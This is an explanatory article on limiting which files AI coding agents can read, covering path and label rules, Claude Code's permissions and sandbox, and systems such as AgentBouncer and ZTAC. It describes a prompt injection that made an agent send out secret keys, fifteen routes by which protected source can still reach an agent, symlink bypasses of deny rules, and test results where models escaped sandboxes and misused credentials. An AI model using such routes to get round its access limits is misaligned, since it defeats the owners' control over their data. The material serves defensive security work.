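# Limiting which files and data an AI agent can use: rules based on path, label, content and provenance

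## What an access limit on an AI agent has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software. It opens and edits files, runs programs and calls online services, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them, and adds the results to the model's context, which is the text the model reads. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. Anything in the context can later appear in an answer, a new file or an email, so an organisation that lets an agent work with its files has good reason to block access to some of them.

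Rules that limit an agent's access come in four kinds. A path rule names a file or folder by its location, such as "do not read anything in /hr". A label rule depends on a mark attached to the file or message, such as "Confidential". A content rule depends on what a program finds when it inspects the data, such as a column of figures that looks like pay. A provenance rule depends on the data's recorded origin and what has happened to it since, so a paragraph drawn from a payroll file can stay restricted after it leaves that file.

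Suppose a company keeps a file called salaries.csv in its HR folder and does not want its agent to use it. A path rule can block everything in /hr, a label rule can block files marked as restricted, a content rule can block text that contains salary figures, and a provenance rule can block data recorded as coming from HR. While the file sits untouched in its folder, all four rules block it. Their results differ once somebody moves the file, copies it or pastes three rows of it into a project plan.

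### How an agent reaches a file

An agent reaches files most directly through the harness's own tools. Claude Code has built-in tools for reading, editing, writing and searching files, and since the harness runs these itself, it can check the requested path against its rules before opening anything. In the Claude Code documentation, Anthropic promises only a "best-effort attempt" to apply reading rules to all of these tools. The same rules also keep a forbidden file out of the context when the user mentions it in a prompt or has it open in a connected code editor.

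Shell commands are harder to cover. Many common commands name the file they open, and Claude Code recognises some of these and applies the file rules to them. It cannot do this for a command that searches a whole folder without naming the files in it, or for a Python script that opens salaries.csv, because the harness checks the text of the command and the filenames do not appear there.

To cover such programs, an administrator needs a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around the programs an agent runs. Every program has to go through the operating system to open a file, so the sandbox also covers programs that the agent starts indirectly through other programs. According to the University of Vermont's guide for its Claude Code users, the sandbox governs shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in reading tool, which only the permission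 rules cover. Keeping the agent out of /hr therefore requires both the sandbox and the permission rules. Users cannot undo a prohibition that the university sets centrally in the permission rules, but they can widen the read access that the sandbox allows.

An agent can get documents from a cloud drive, mail system or database without touching the local disk by using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to agents. A Claude Code settings file can allow or forbid a whole service or one of its tools by name, but it cannot restrict the tool to particular documents. A path rule on /hr does not apply to the copy of salaries.csv in the company's cloud drive.

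The standard for judging all this is fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out in 1975 the principle of complete mediation: the system must check every access to every protected object. It is a demanding principle even for ordinary software, and Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out why agents strain it further. One action by an agent can set off effects in several tools, in other agents to which it has handed part of the job, and in outside services. No single checkpoint lies on all of those paths. The checking can be spread over several points, such as the harness, the operating system and a gateway in front of the connected services, as long as together they catch everything. (They also have to check at the right moment, because a file can change between the check and the use.)

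### Why the user's own permissions are too broad

On most computers, a program runs with the rights of the person who starts it. If the head of HR can open salaries.csv, so can her agent when she asks it to tidy the holiday calendar, even though that task doesn't require pay data.

With conventional software this is often tolerable, since each program does a known set of things. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, compares agents with phone apps. An Android developer builds an app for fixed tasks and picks its permissions from a list, which the user can check before installing it. Nobody can draw up that list in advance for an agent, because its task arrives in plain language and may change halfway through. The principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions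 its task requires, still applies, but it is much harder to say what an agent's task requires. Zhou and Zhang add that two routes to the same goal can require quite different permissions. For example, an agent preparing a report can process the records on the user's machine or send them to a hosted service, and only the second option gives another company the records.

Broad permissions also make an agent useful to attackers. In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The attacker doesn't need access to the protected file because the deputy already has it. Ordinary permission checks don't detect the attack because the deputy is allowed to take each action. Language models are easy to trick this way because they receive instructions and data in one stream of text, so they can treat a sentence in a document as a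 request from the user.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that used instructions hidden in a code file. When the agent read the file as part of its work, it followed the instructions, opened a file of secret keys on the developer's machine, and sent the contents out in the address lookups made by an ordinary network-testing command. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for this one. The developer was allowed to read the keys, and the agent inherited that permission.

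### Why an instruction to the model is not a boundary

The simplest limit is a sentence in the prompt, such as "do not read anything in /hr". Anthropic says that in Claude Code the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt, or in a project's file of standing instructions for the agent, affect what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

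Anthropic used a test called Siren to measure how far a model's good behaviour can be relied on by itself. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, which gives a model routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful for the task outside. In some scenarios, the model cannot finish without getting out. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, the most recent Claude models, including Mythos 5.2, misused credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 0.6 to 1.6% of cases, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The figure was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Misuse here means a use that any reasonable reading of the task rules out.

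These rates fall steeply within one family of models, which gives some support to the view that training alone will solve the problem, but even the lowest is above zero. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary office work is probably lower, though an attacker would also try to tempt it.

A second part of O'Rahilly and Kaviani's work tests a written prohibition directly, which these figures do not. It uses a wider count of how often a model reached outside the sandbox at all, even just to look. Recent Claude models did so in a fifth to a third of cases. The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions, including a ban on reading the host machine's files outside the workspace. According to Clubic, this cut the rate by 68 to 96%, depending on the model. Recent models still went outside in roughly 2% of cases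 or fewer, and Mythos 5 in nearly a quarter.

A written rule helps a great deal, but how often agents still break it depends on the model. The remaining violations don't require ill will. In a typical case, Clubic reports, the agent finds a credential outside the sandbox and uses it, believing that its task allows this. The recent models also raised the possibility of a test in their written reasoning in 43 to 67% of scenarios. The researchers do not know whether suspicion or training made these models careful, so their low figures call for caution.

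A team at the software company Intuit tested whether AI agents keep to their rules when an attacker pushes them to break them. The team gave thirteen open-source models ten simulated jobs, each with its own tools and prohibitions. On a scale where higher means better rule-keeping, the best models scored about 0.88 to 0.89 and a few of the smallest scored below 0.40, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* (2025). Larger models did not reliably do better. Some models that refused most harmful requests in conversation still broke rules once they had tools. Models have improved a lot since then, and this last finding matters more than the exact scores.

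*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. A well-behaved model leaves less for the other defences to stop, but the system's security must not depend on that good behaviour alone. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a boundary is real if its limits "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

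### Names, inodes and labels: AppArmor and SELinux

Whatever enforces the limit outside the model has to recognise the file, which is harder than it looks because a file and its name are separate things on a Linux disk. The path, /hr/salaries.csv, is a route through the folders. The inode is the file system's own record of the file, and it stays the same when the name changes. A hard link is a second name for the same inode, with the same standing as the original name. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and it stops working if someone deletes the file at that path.

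AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems in the Linux kernel, both restrict programs more tightly than the user's ordinary permissions do. AppArmor gives each program a profile, which lists the paths it may read, write or run. SELinux labels programs and files, and applies a policy that sets which program labels may use which file labels. It stores a file's label in the file's extended attributes, which are small fields of data that the file system keeps alongside the contents.

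Suppose the company's agent may read everything in /shared and nothing in /hr. Under AppArmor, the agent's profile lists /shared and leaves out /hr. Under SELinux, the policy allows the agent to read files with the label used in /shared, but not files with the HR label, such as salaries.csv.

| What someone does with salaries.csv | AppArmor (path) | SELinux (label) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it to /shared | The agent can read it | The agent still cannot read it |
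| Makes a hard link to it in /shared | The agent can read it under the new name, unless the system restricts such links | The agent still cannot read it |
| Makes a symbolic link to it in /shared | The agent still cannot read it | The agent still cannot read it |
| Copies it to /shared | The agent can read the copy | The agent can read the copy, unless the person copying chose to keep the label |

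Moving a file changes its path but not its label, so path-based and label-based systems can treat the moved file differently. Red Hat's *Maintaining SELinux Labels* describes an administrator who moves a web page from a home folder into the web server's folder. The file keeps its home-folder label, so the server cannot read it. A hard link has the same effect because it adds a new name for an existing inode, which keeps its label. A symbolic link bypasses neither system, because the kernel follows it to the real file before either system checks access.

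Copying defeats both. A copy is a new file with a new inode, and by default SELinux labels it according to the folder it lands in. If the copy overwrites an existing file, it takes that file's label. Archiving files with the standard tar program also loses their labels, unless the user asks to keep them. Red Hat advises administrators to copy files rather than move them, so that they pick up the right label for their new location. That advice suits a web page but not salaries.csv, because the shared folder's label would let the agent read it.

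An agent that cannot read salaries.csv cannot copy it, but a colleague or a nightly backup can, for reasons unrelated to the rule. Moving a file or linking to it doesn't require permission to read it, only permission to change the folders involved.

### Seven changes to the same data

A move and a copy are the mildest things that can happen to the data in salaries.csv. Any rule meant to protect it has to cope with seven changes:

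1. Someone renames or moves the file, and it turns up as /shared/budget-draft.csv.
2. The agent reaches the file through a link in a folder it may use.
3. Someone copies the file, and the original stays in /hr.
4. Someone converts or excerpts it, say by exporting it as a PDF or pasting three rows into a project plan.
5. A model summarises it: "engineers earn about a fifth more than the sales team".
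6. Someone encodes the data or hides it in another file, such as a compressed archive or an image.
7. A version history or a search index keeps the data after the file itself has changed or gone.

Renaming or linking a file doesn't change its inode, so a system that identifies files by inode can still track it. Copying and the later steps produce either a new file or no file. A summary of salaries.csv may contain none of the file's figures, and at first it exists only in the model's context, where file system rules don't apply. SELinux can track a file through renaming and linking, but by default it does not track copies. AppArmor can lose track of a file when someone renames it.

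Some of these changes are more worrying than others. A company whose staff handle the payroll in only one program has little risk from stray excerpts. In most offices, though, I expect copies and pasted rows to be far more common than deliberate encoding, because people make them all day at work.

### Opening, changing and passing on

Saying that an agent "may not use" a file is vague, because it combines three separate questions: whether the agent may open the file, whether it may change the file, and where the data may go afterwards.

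A system can let an agent read files that it can't change. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code can read files outside the folder it is working in, which helps it find system libraries, but can write only inside the project. This protects the rest of the disk from damage, but it doesn't keep salaries.csv secret. To do that, an administrator has to add a rule against reading the file or turn on the setting that blocks reads outside the working folders. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file also stops the main editing tools from changing it, but the notebook editing tool needs its own rule. Write access can also undo a limit on reading, since an agent that can rewrite its own permission settings or move a file out of a forbidden folder can give itself access.

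An access limit also has to decide where data may go after the agent has properly opened a file. Suppose the head of HR lets an agent read salaries.csv to work out the cost of a 3% raise. The agent may open the file but doesn't need to change it. A path rule on /hr can't settle whether the agent may then send the total to the finance department or the individual rows to an outside consultant, because the rule applies only when the file is opened. Zhou and Zhang treat reading a record, passing it to a hosted service, sharing a draft with a second agent and delivering the result as four decisions, each with its own permission. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier listed control over information after its release as a separate level of protection. The main technique for this is information-flow control, which labels data and carries the labels through every computation.

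An agent that may not open salaries.csv can still leak the salary data if that data also appears somewhere the agent can read. Once a colleague has pasted three rows into the project plan, the agent can read them with full permission, and only a check on what leaves the system will keep them out of its next email.

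## Rules on paths and commands: keeping solver source code from a coding agent

A path rule can stop protecting data once somebody moves or copies the file. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case where path rules are inadequate even if nobody moves or copies the file. Shobhan Roy uses Claude Code on a flow solver, a program that computes how fluids move. He uses an agent because it can edit the solver's code, run a compiler to turn the code into a working program, read the compiler's error messages and correct its edits.

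Solvers of this kind often combine an open-source base with a research group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. The models may be unpublished, or their licence may let the group publish results but not share the algorithms. If the agent reads a file containing such a model, the text enters the context and leaves the machine. But the solver doesn't build without those files, so Roy wanted a rule that lets the compiler read them and blocks the agent from doing so.

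Roy defines "the agent" to include the harness's file tools, the shell and every program started from it, any connected MCP server, and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at fixed points in its work). All of these can put text in front of the model. He accepts one leak through compiler error messages, which may quote the line the compiler rejects, because the agent needs those messages. The rule is therefore weaker than noninterference, which requires that nothing the agent sees depend on the protected files.

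### Four mechanisms, and none that can name the reader

Four mechanisms stand between Roy's agent and the files.

| Mechanism | What its rules can refer to | Does it enforce them? |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A user account and the folders visible inside the container | Yes |
| Permission rules in the harness | The text of a command, or a path | Yes |
| Sandbox | A path | Yes |
| Instruction file | Anything, including the purpose of a read | No |

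A container is an isolated environment where programs can access only the folders that someone has mounted, meaning made available there. Leaving a folder out protects it well, but the protection depends on what else is mounted. In July 2026 the folder limit in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, failed because the product had mounted the user's whole disk. Roy can't leave his protected files out because the compiler runs inside the container and needs them.

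The permission rules include a deny list of commands and paths, and the harness refuses any tool call that matches an entry. The instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each session, can state Roy's rule in full but, like any instruction to the model, does not enforce it.

None of the three enforced mechanisms can let the compiler read a file while blocking the agent from reading it. Both make the request from the same user account in the same container, and the compiler runs as a child process of the agent's shell. The two reads differ only in their purpose and in where the text goes. The compiler turns the text into machine code on the same computer, while the agent's read puts it into the agent's context.

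Roy judges all this from the position of an ordinary user, who can't rewrite the harness or load a security policy into the host machine's kernel. An administrator of that machine has more options.

### How Claude Code divides the work

Anthropic's current documentation mostly supports this account and adds detail about the order of the rules. Claude Code checks prohibitions first, then rules that ask the user, then permissions. According to Anthropic, the first match decides, so a permission can't make an exception to a prohibition. For example, a user who forbids a folder can't then permit one program to read it.

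Rules on shell commands match the text that the model writes. Claude Code splits a chained command into its parts and looks inside some common wrappers, but Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form of the command that the model usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program. Rules against reading a path now also cover files that a shell command reads through redirection, and they follow symbolic links to the real file.

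No other settings file can override a prohibition. But on a machine with no centrally managed settings and no team or enterprise login, a "mod" (a plug-in that runs its own code inside Claude Code) can approve a prohibited call.

The sandbox is off by default, and several of its other defaults also favour convenience, as Anthropic documents:

- Sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, until somebody lists the paths to block.
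- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands with no sandbox, unless a setting tells it to stop.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try it again outside. A rule that already permits the command also approves that second attempt.

An administrator can change all three. Hooks and local MCP servers always run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine.

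Claude Code merges the paths in the permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so once the sandbox is on, a single rule against reading salaries.csv applies to both the file tools and the shell commands. This works well for a secret that no program needs.

For Roy's files, the same rule blocks too much because it also stops the compiler. The workaround is to list commands that run outside the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that a listed command runs with the user's full access. The exemption depends on the command's wording, so if it covers the compiler in general, it also covers the mode in which the compiler prints the source text instead of compiling it.

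### Fifteen routes to the protected text

Roy listed fifteen ways the protected text could reach the agent's context and worked out which mechanism in his configuration would block each one.

| What refuses the read | Routes | Kinds of route |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | An ordinary command that prints the file; a command that encodes it as text |
| Sandbox alone | 7 | A script or shell feature that opens the file without using a listed command; a link to the file; a listed program started in an unlisted way |
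| Permission rules alone | 1 | The harness's own file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler in a mode that prints source; a build recipe that prints the file; the version history; an MCP server; a hook |

The container refuses none of the fifteen, because the files sit in the project folder that it has to mount.

The deny list misses the seven routes that only the sandbox catches, just as it misses the Python script that opens salaries.csv, because the text of the command matches nothing on the list.

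The last row is more serious because each of its five routes runs a program that the rules already permit. Roy considers the compiler the most important, since the build can't work unless the compiler is allowed to read the files, and the leak uses that permission. The version history leaks because the repository holds earlier copies of Roy's protected files, and the version-control program can print them without accessing the path that the rules name.

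This evidence comes mostly from reasoning. Roy tested only two of the fifteen routes, the plain read and the encoded one, against decoy files in July 2026, and the harness blocked both. The table has sixty entries, one for each route and mechanism. Four come directly from the rules, five repeat Anthropic's statements, and 21 are Roy's inferences from those statements or from the way shells behave. The other thirty follow because the container and the instruction file never block anything. Nobody else checked the classification.

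Roy explains that successfully reading the real files would have disclosed their contents, while a failed attempt would only show that one way of writing one command doesn't work. This is a good reason to leave the real files alone, but a weaker reason not to use the decoys, since reading those would have confirmed a gap without harming anyone.

The exact counts also depend on the software version. Anthropic now documents a check on redirected input, so a path-based read rule should catch at least one of the seven routes that Roy says only the sandbox blocks. He expects such changes and asks readers to rely on his general findings rather than the counts. The five uncovered routes seem more likely to stay open, because Anthropic still places hooks and MCP servers outside the sandbox, and Claude Code by default runs read-only version-control commands without asking the user.

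### Exclusions in Codex, Copilot and Cursor

Other coding agents also exclude files by path, with their own mechanisms. These mechanisms differ mainly in which parts of the agent they apply to.

OpenAI's Codex comes closest to a sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that set paths to "read", "write" or "deny" for the commands Codex runs on the user's machine. A more specific path overrides a broader one, so a profile can block a folder but allow access to one folder inside it. Claude Code's prohibitions mostly don't allow such exceptions. A profile can also block all files that match a pattern, such as names ending in ".env", which often contain passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts. The user can limit the search depth, but a limit set too low could leave deeply nested files unprotected. A profile's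 file rules are based on paths and kinds of access, so they can't treat a compiler differently from any other command.

GitHub Copilot's "content exclusion" began as a way to keep files out of code suggestions and chat answers. Administrators list the paths or filename patterns to exclude, as GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* explains. According to a note that Roy quotes from GitHub's site, which he consulted in October 2026, neither the Copilot command-line tool nor agent mode in code editors supports these exclusions. The note was already out of date about the command-line tool. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) had announced support in that tool and the Copilot app on 2 September. The announcement doesn't mention agent mode in editors.

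In documentation from August, GitHub lists two further gaps. The exclusions don't apply to symbolic links or to repositories on remote file systems. Copilot may also pick up information about an excluded file indirectly, because a code editor reads the whole project and shows details such as types and definitions. This resembles Roy's compiler problem, because the editor is allowed to read the file and passes on part of what it reads.

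In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, users can list excluded files in an "ignore file" called .cursorignore. The agent's own tools respect the list, but Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still read the files. Cursor also has a sandbox for terminal commands. In the forum thread *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, a user reported that the sandbox applied the list in some folders but not in others. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that the sandbox enforces the list only when the project is under version control with Git, because otherwise it might have to search an enormous folder tree. The user answered that the sandbox should refuse to start in that case, since people who see a sandbox and an ignore file will assume that the sandbox enforces the file. That seems right, because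 users can work around a documented gap but get no warning when the protection lapses in a folder without Git.

The same file can have different effects in different products. Programmers use .gitignore to list files that version control should skip. Cursor also keeps those files from its agent, while Docker hides them from its agent's listings and searches but still lets the agent open them. Docker has a stricter file, .agentsignore, that blocks reading and writing through the agent's file tools, but it warns that this "is not a sandbox". In Claude Code, a file named .claudeignore has no effect.

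### Five weeks of a deny list

According to Roy's records, he revised one deny list four times over five weeks, although it protected the same two targets throughout, a directory and a single file. The list grew from 14 rules to 488, then to 540, 556 and 586. The number of different command names in it rose from 10 to 128, then to 141 and 145, and the last revision added none.

Those figures show only that Roy had stopped thinking of new names, not that the list was nearly complete. The list permits any program it doesn't name, including newly installed ones that can open files.

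The fourth revision exposed a different kind of mistake, in which fifteen commands on the list were forbidden to touch the protected directory but not the protected file. A person reading 586 rules would probably not have spotted this. The script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each target, and nothing compared the two lists. Each rule covers one command and one target, so the rule language cannot require the same protection for both targets. Roy now generates all the rules from a single inventory of protected targets, which closes this gap.

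The rules also interfered with other work. In seven weeks of ordinary research, from June to the end of July 2026, Roy counted 64 refused commands. In 54 of these, the agent had chained several commands together and only one broke a rule, but the harness refused the whole batch. Often the agent was rebuilding the solver and tried to delete the old build folder, configure the solver and compile it in one batch. A rule against deletion stopped all three steps.

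Very few of the 64 refusals concerned the secret models. Roy attributed 28 to rules that confine the agent to certain places and 26 to rules against destructive commands. Five were deliberate tests, one fitted no category, and four concerned a protected target. Four is a minimum, because a refusal that also fitted another category was counted there instead. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files, though a project whose staff edit such files every day would probably have a different record. The count omits refusals by the built-in file tools because Roy's search of the transcripts could not find them.

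### Purpose-based access control and type enforcement

Roy wants the kind of rule that security researchers call purpose-based access control, which allows or refuses an access according to what it is for. Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li, whose 2008 paper Roy draws on, listed three ways for a system to learn the purpose. It can ask whoever makes the request, which requires complete trust in them. It can register a program in advance for one fixed purpose, which fails for programs that serve several. Or it can try to infer it, which is hard to do accurately.

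Roy's instruction file is a form of asking, since it relies on the agent to respect the purpose. Exempting the build from the deny list is a form of registration, and it fails for the reason Byun and Li gave, which is that a build can serve many purposes. Their remedy was to check a declared purpose against something the requester doesn't control. Roy's harness has nothing suitable for this check, since the agent writes the command line that the permission rules inspect.

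An operating system can observe which program opened a file, which program started that one, and where the output went, but it can't directly observe the purpose. Type enforcement, which W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed in 1985, restricts access based on which program is opening the file. It assigns each running program to a "domain" and each file to a "type", and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. Anything missing from the table is forbidden, which is the reverse of a deny list, and an auditor can check the whole policy by reading the table.

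SELinux, the Linux version of this idea, can move a process into a new domain when the process starts a particular program. An administrator could therefore give the solver's secret files a type that the compiler's domain can read but the agent's domain can't. Roy's setup lacks this mechanism, and he can't add it because that requires control of the host machine's kernel.

Type enforcement would still leave him with a problem. The agent is allowed to start the compiler and read its output, so it can ask the compiler to print a file that it may not open itself. This is the confused deputy again, with the compiler as the trusted program. Roy concludes that a complete check would have to do four things:

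1. It would act when a program opens a file, since a command only names a program.
2. It would not extend the reader's permission to other programs that the reader starts.
3. It would not let the agent gain the permission by starting the permitted program.
4. It would limit what the permitted program can hand back.

He found no system that does the third. ActPlane, a 2026 research system that enforces rules by tracking which process started which, can express his rule. But the compiler then inherits the agent's restrictions, so the build fails unless the user adds an exception that the agent can exploit.

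### What the build gives back

The fourth requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because almost everything a build produces contains something from the protected files. An error message quotes the line that caused it. Preprocessed source, an intermediate form that compilers can print, may contain the entire file. The finished program contains the models' numerical constants and the names of routines, and a debug build can also contain file paths and line-number tables. Removing the debugging information and the names leaves mainly the constants. Groups that distribute a proprietary model as a compiled program accept a similar exposure, even though a determined person may be able to reconstruct part of the model.

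A build counts as a conversion among the seven changes. It runs many times a day and writes its results to new files at new paths. A rule on the source folder doesn't cover those files or the copies in the version history.

An ordinary user can do better by running the build under a second user account. That account owns the protected files, which are stored outside the part of the disk the agent can see. The agent's request names only a version of its own code. The second account then runs a build recipe the agent can't edit and sends back a filtered reply. This blocks the version-history route and prevents the agent from choosing the compiler's output mode.

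Roy says the arrangement only approximates his rule, because the protection now depends on the filter. If the reply contains only "passed" or "failed", the agent can't tell what to correct, so the edit-build-fix loop no longer works. If it contains the full error message, it may include a line of protected code. A person also has to maintain the build recipe, which is some of the work the agent was supposed to do. For licensed models that rarely change, I think this is clearly the best option an ordinary user has. It is much less suitable for a group that wants the agent to help write the secret models.

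### Letting a model judge each access

The mechanisms so far all rely on rules written in advance. Another approach is to have a second language model judge each action in light of the task. Claude Code's auto mode does a version of this. According to Anthropic, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it considers unsafe. But a command can do things its text doesn't reveal.

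Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, move the judgement down to the operating system. A program that wants to open a file, start another program or connect to a network has to ask the kernel through a system call. AgentBouncer pauses these calls and decides on each one before the kernel carries it out. It works in six steps:

1. **Interception.** A standard Linux feature passes the relevant system calls to AgentBouncer. Network traffic goes through a proxy, which for web requests can see the full address and the content being sent.
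2. **Earlier decisions.** AgentBouncer checks whether it has already judged the same request during the current task. If so, it repeats that decision.
3. **Preset profile.** Otherwise it consults a fixed list of 60 permissions for routine needs, such as running system programs and reading the shared libraries they depend on. Users can add prohibitions, but the default list has none.
4. **Folder-wide permissions.** It then checks whether an earlier decision opened a whole folder that contains the requested file.
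5. **The arbiter.** If nothing has settled the request, a language model receives the user's task, the agent's stated reason, the tool call and the request itself. It judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe, however necessary. The less necessary an access seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe.
6. **Storage.** AgentBouncer keeps the decision in a cache until the task ends. The arbiter may extend a permission to a whole folder if everything in it seems equally safe.

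When AgentBouncer refuses a call, the call fails with an ordinary permission error, the rest of the program continues, and the agent receives a note about what happened. In one test, a tool presented as a code patch checker also tried to delete a system file holding group passwords. AgentBouncer refused only the deletion, so the tool still checked the patch and the agent finished its task.

The shortcuts make the method practical. An average task without an attack involved 28,167 decisions, and the arbiter made 7.8 of them. Sending every request to the arbiter would have taken about 25 hours and cost about $13 per task.

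Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks while the agent worked on real software bugs. The attacks combined 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or overwriting credentials, with four ways of delivering them: an instruction hidden in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, and code inside the repository that runs during normal testing. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% without a defence to 10.59% (36 of 340).

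The protection had little effect on the agent's success rate. On 85 tasks without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, a difference of about one task, which is probably not meaningful. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute, and less than half a cent in model costs.

Joos and Pradel tested fixed rules on their own by removing the arbiter and having the system refuse everything outside the preset profile. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks solved fell to 8.24%, mainly because the agent could no longer write to the repository. A looser profile would have allowed those writes, so the test overstates how much fixed rules in general hinder an agent. It does support the narrower point that a single list for all tasks will be too strict for some or too loose for others. Some requests can't be classified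 in advance, because the same action, such as adding a line to a user's shell configuration file, is necessary in one task and a likely sign of an attack in another.

The timing of the check also matters. AgentSentinel, an earlier system, watches what programs do and kills a process after it has done something harmful. It let 33.82% of the attacks succeed, and in 24 cases the attack did its full damage before AgentSentinel reacted.

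### What AgentBouncer leaves open

Most of the 36 successful attacks did something that doesn't look harmful by itself, such as reading a potentially sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Attacks that could write into the task description, which the arbiter reads, succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the rate of the others.

Joos and Pradel aim to keep data from reaching an attacker. They assume that the agent may read secrets on the machine and that the company running the language model can be trusted with whatever it receives, so they treat a read that goes no further as a minor failure. For Roy, the harm is done when the text enters the context. The 10.59% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well AgentBouncer would enforce his rule.

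AgentBouncer's cache is also a weakness for his purpose. The system meets his first requirement, since it checks files when programs open them, and the arbiter receives the command, so it might well distinguish an ordinary compilation from an attempt to print the source. But the cache identifies a request only by the operation, the file and whether the access is a read or a write, not by the program making it. Once the arbiter has let the compiler open a protected file, the stored decision would let any other program open it in the same way until the task ends. A fixed prohibition in the profile wouldn't help, because it would stop the compiler too.

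A modified version of AgentBouncer could include the program's identity in the cache, or could send every request for a protected file to the arbiter, which would take about three seconds per request. Nobody has tested either change on a case like Roy's. Neither would check the compiler's output, which goes back to the agent after the file access that AgentBouncer judged.

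## Checking the file instead of its name: the ZTAC broker

A path rule protects a file only if the path in a request leads to the file that the rule's author had in mind. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published exploits against coding agents to cases where a check approves a name and a later step turns that name into something else, such as a different file or program. To prevent this, Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), works out which file a request leads to, applies the rules to that file, and then makes sure that it opens the same one.

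### How a name and a file come apart

Suppose an agent works in a project folder that has a subfolder called hr, and a rule forbids it to read anything in hr. A program that only compares the requested path with the rule can let salaries.csv through in five ways:

- A symbolic link called notes/budget.csv points to hr/salaries.csv, so the requested path doesn't mention hr.
- A hard link gives salaries.csv the second name notes/budget.csv.
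- The request asks for HR/Salaries.csv. On a Mac's default file system this opens the same file, but a comparison that respects letter case finds no match.
- Someone renames hr to archive. Every file in the folder now has a new path, although nobody touched the files themselves.
- The path is harmless when the program checks it, but someone replaces a folder on that path with a link to hr before the program opens the file.

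Security researchers have known about these gaps for decades. Agents make them easier to exploit, because an agent that follows a planted instruction can create the links and rename the folders itself. A repository downloaded from the internet can also already contain links.

Commey finds the same gap beyond paths. A rule on a command checks the command's text, but what the command does depends on its options. The version-control program git can load settings from a folder the user never chose, and those settings can make it run other programs. A person who approves a request is relying on its description, and the thing described may change before the agent acts.

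### TOMOYO Linux and the case for names

Linux developers argued in the 2000s about whether security rules should be based on file paths. TOMOYO Linux, a security system begun in 2003 with sponsorship from the Japanese company NTT DATA, uses path-based rules, as AppArmor does. The main objection, explained in Corbet's *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security* (2008), is that one file with two names can fall under two different policies. SELinux's developers thought that rules should apply to the file itself or to a label on it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, ruled that path-based systems were acceptable anyway, and part of TOMOYO entered the kernel in June 2009.

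TOMOYO's developers knew about the weakness. *The role of "pathname based access control" in security* (Handa, 2008) gives the example of the file where Linux stores users' encrypted passwords. If a path-based system lets an attacker link this file into a temporary folder and read files there, the attacker can read it. Handa concluded that a path-based system must also control name changes. TOMOYO therefore checks the old and new names together whenever a program renames or links a file. Handa also advised administrators to forbid name changes by default.

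Handa also argued that labels alone aren't enough, because other programs use a file's name to decide what to do with it. A web server has to read both its password file and its home page, but it sends only the home page to visitors. If someone gives the password file the home page's name, the server publishes the passwords, and a label that lets it read both files doesn't prevent that. TOMOYO's page in the Linux kernel documentation still describes the two methods as complementary.

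### Claude Code's deny rules and symbolic links

The weakness reappeared in coding agents. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-59829 in the public catalogue of software flaws, reports that Claude Code could read a file despite a user's deny rule if it could reach a symbolic link to that file. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.120 and confirmed it in its advisory, GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996.

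The fix did not fully solve the problem. *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), published in February 2026 by the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the same failure in versions before 2.1.7. Both entries carry a severity score of 2.3 out of 10, partly because the attack needs a suitable link to exist already. The low score makes sense for the average user, but someone who wrote a deny rule to protect payroll data would probably consider the flaw more serious.

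Links can also mislead the person meant to catch such mistakes. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reported that six products, including Claude Code and Cursor, could ask for approval to edit a harmless-looking project file when the edit would actually follow a link and change a sensitive file elsewhere.

### The gap between check and use

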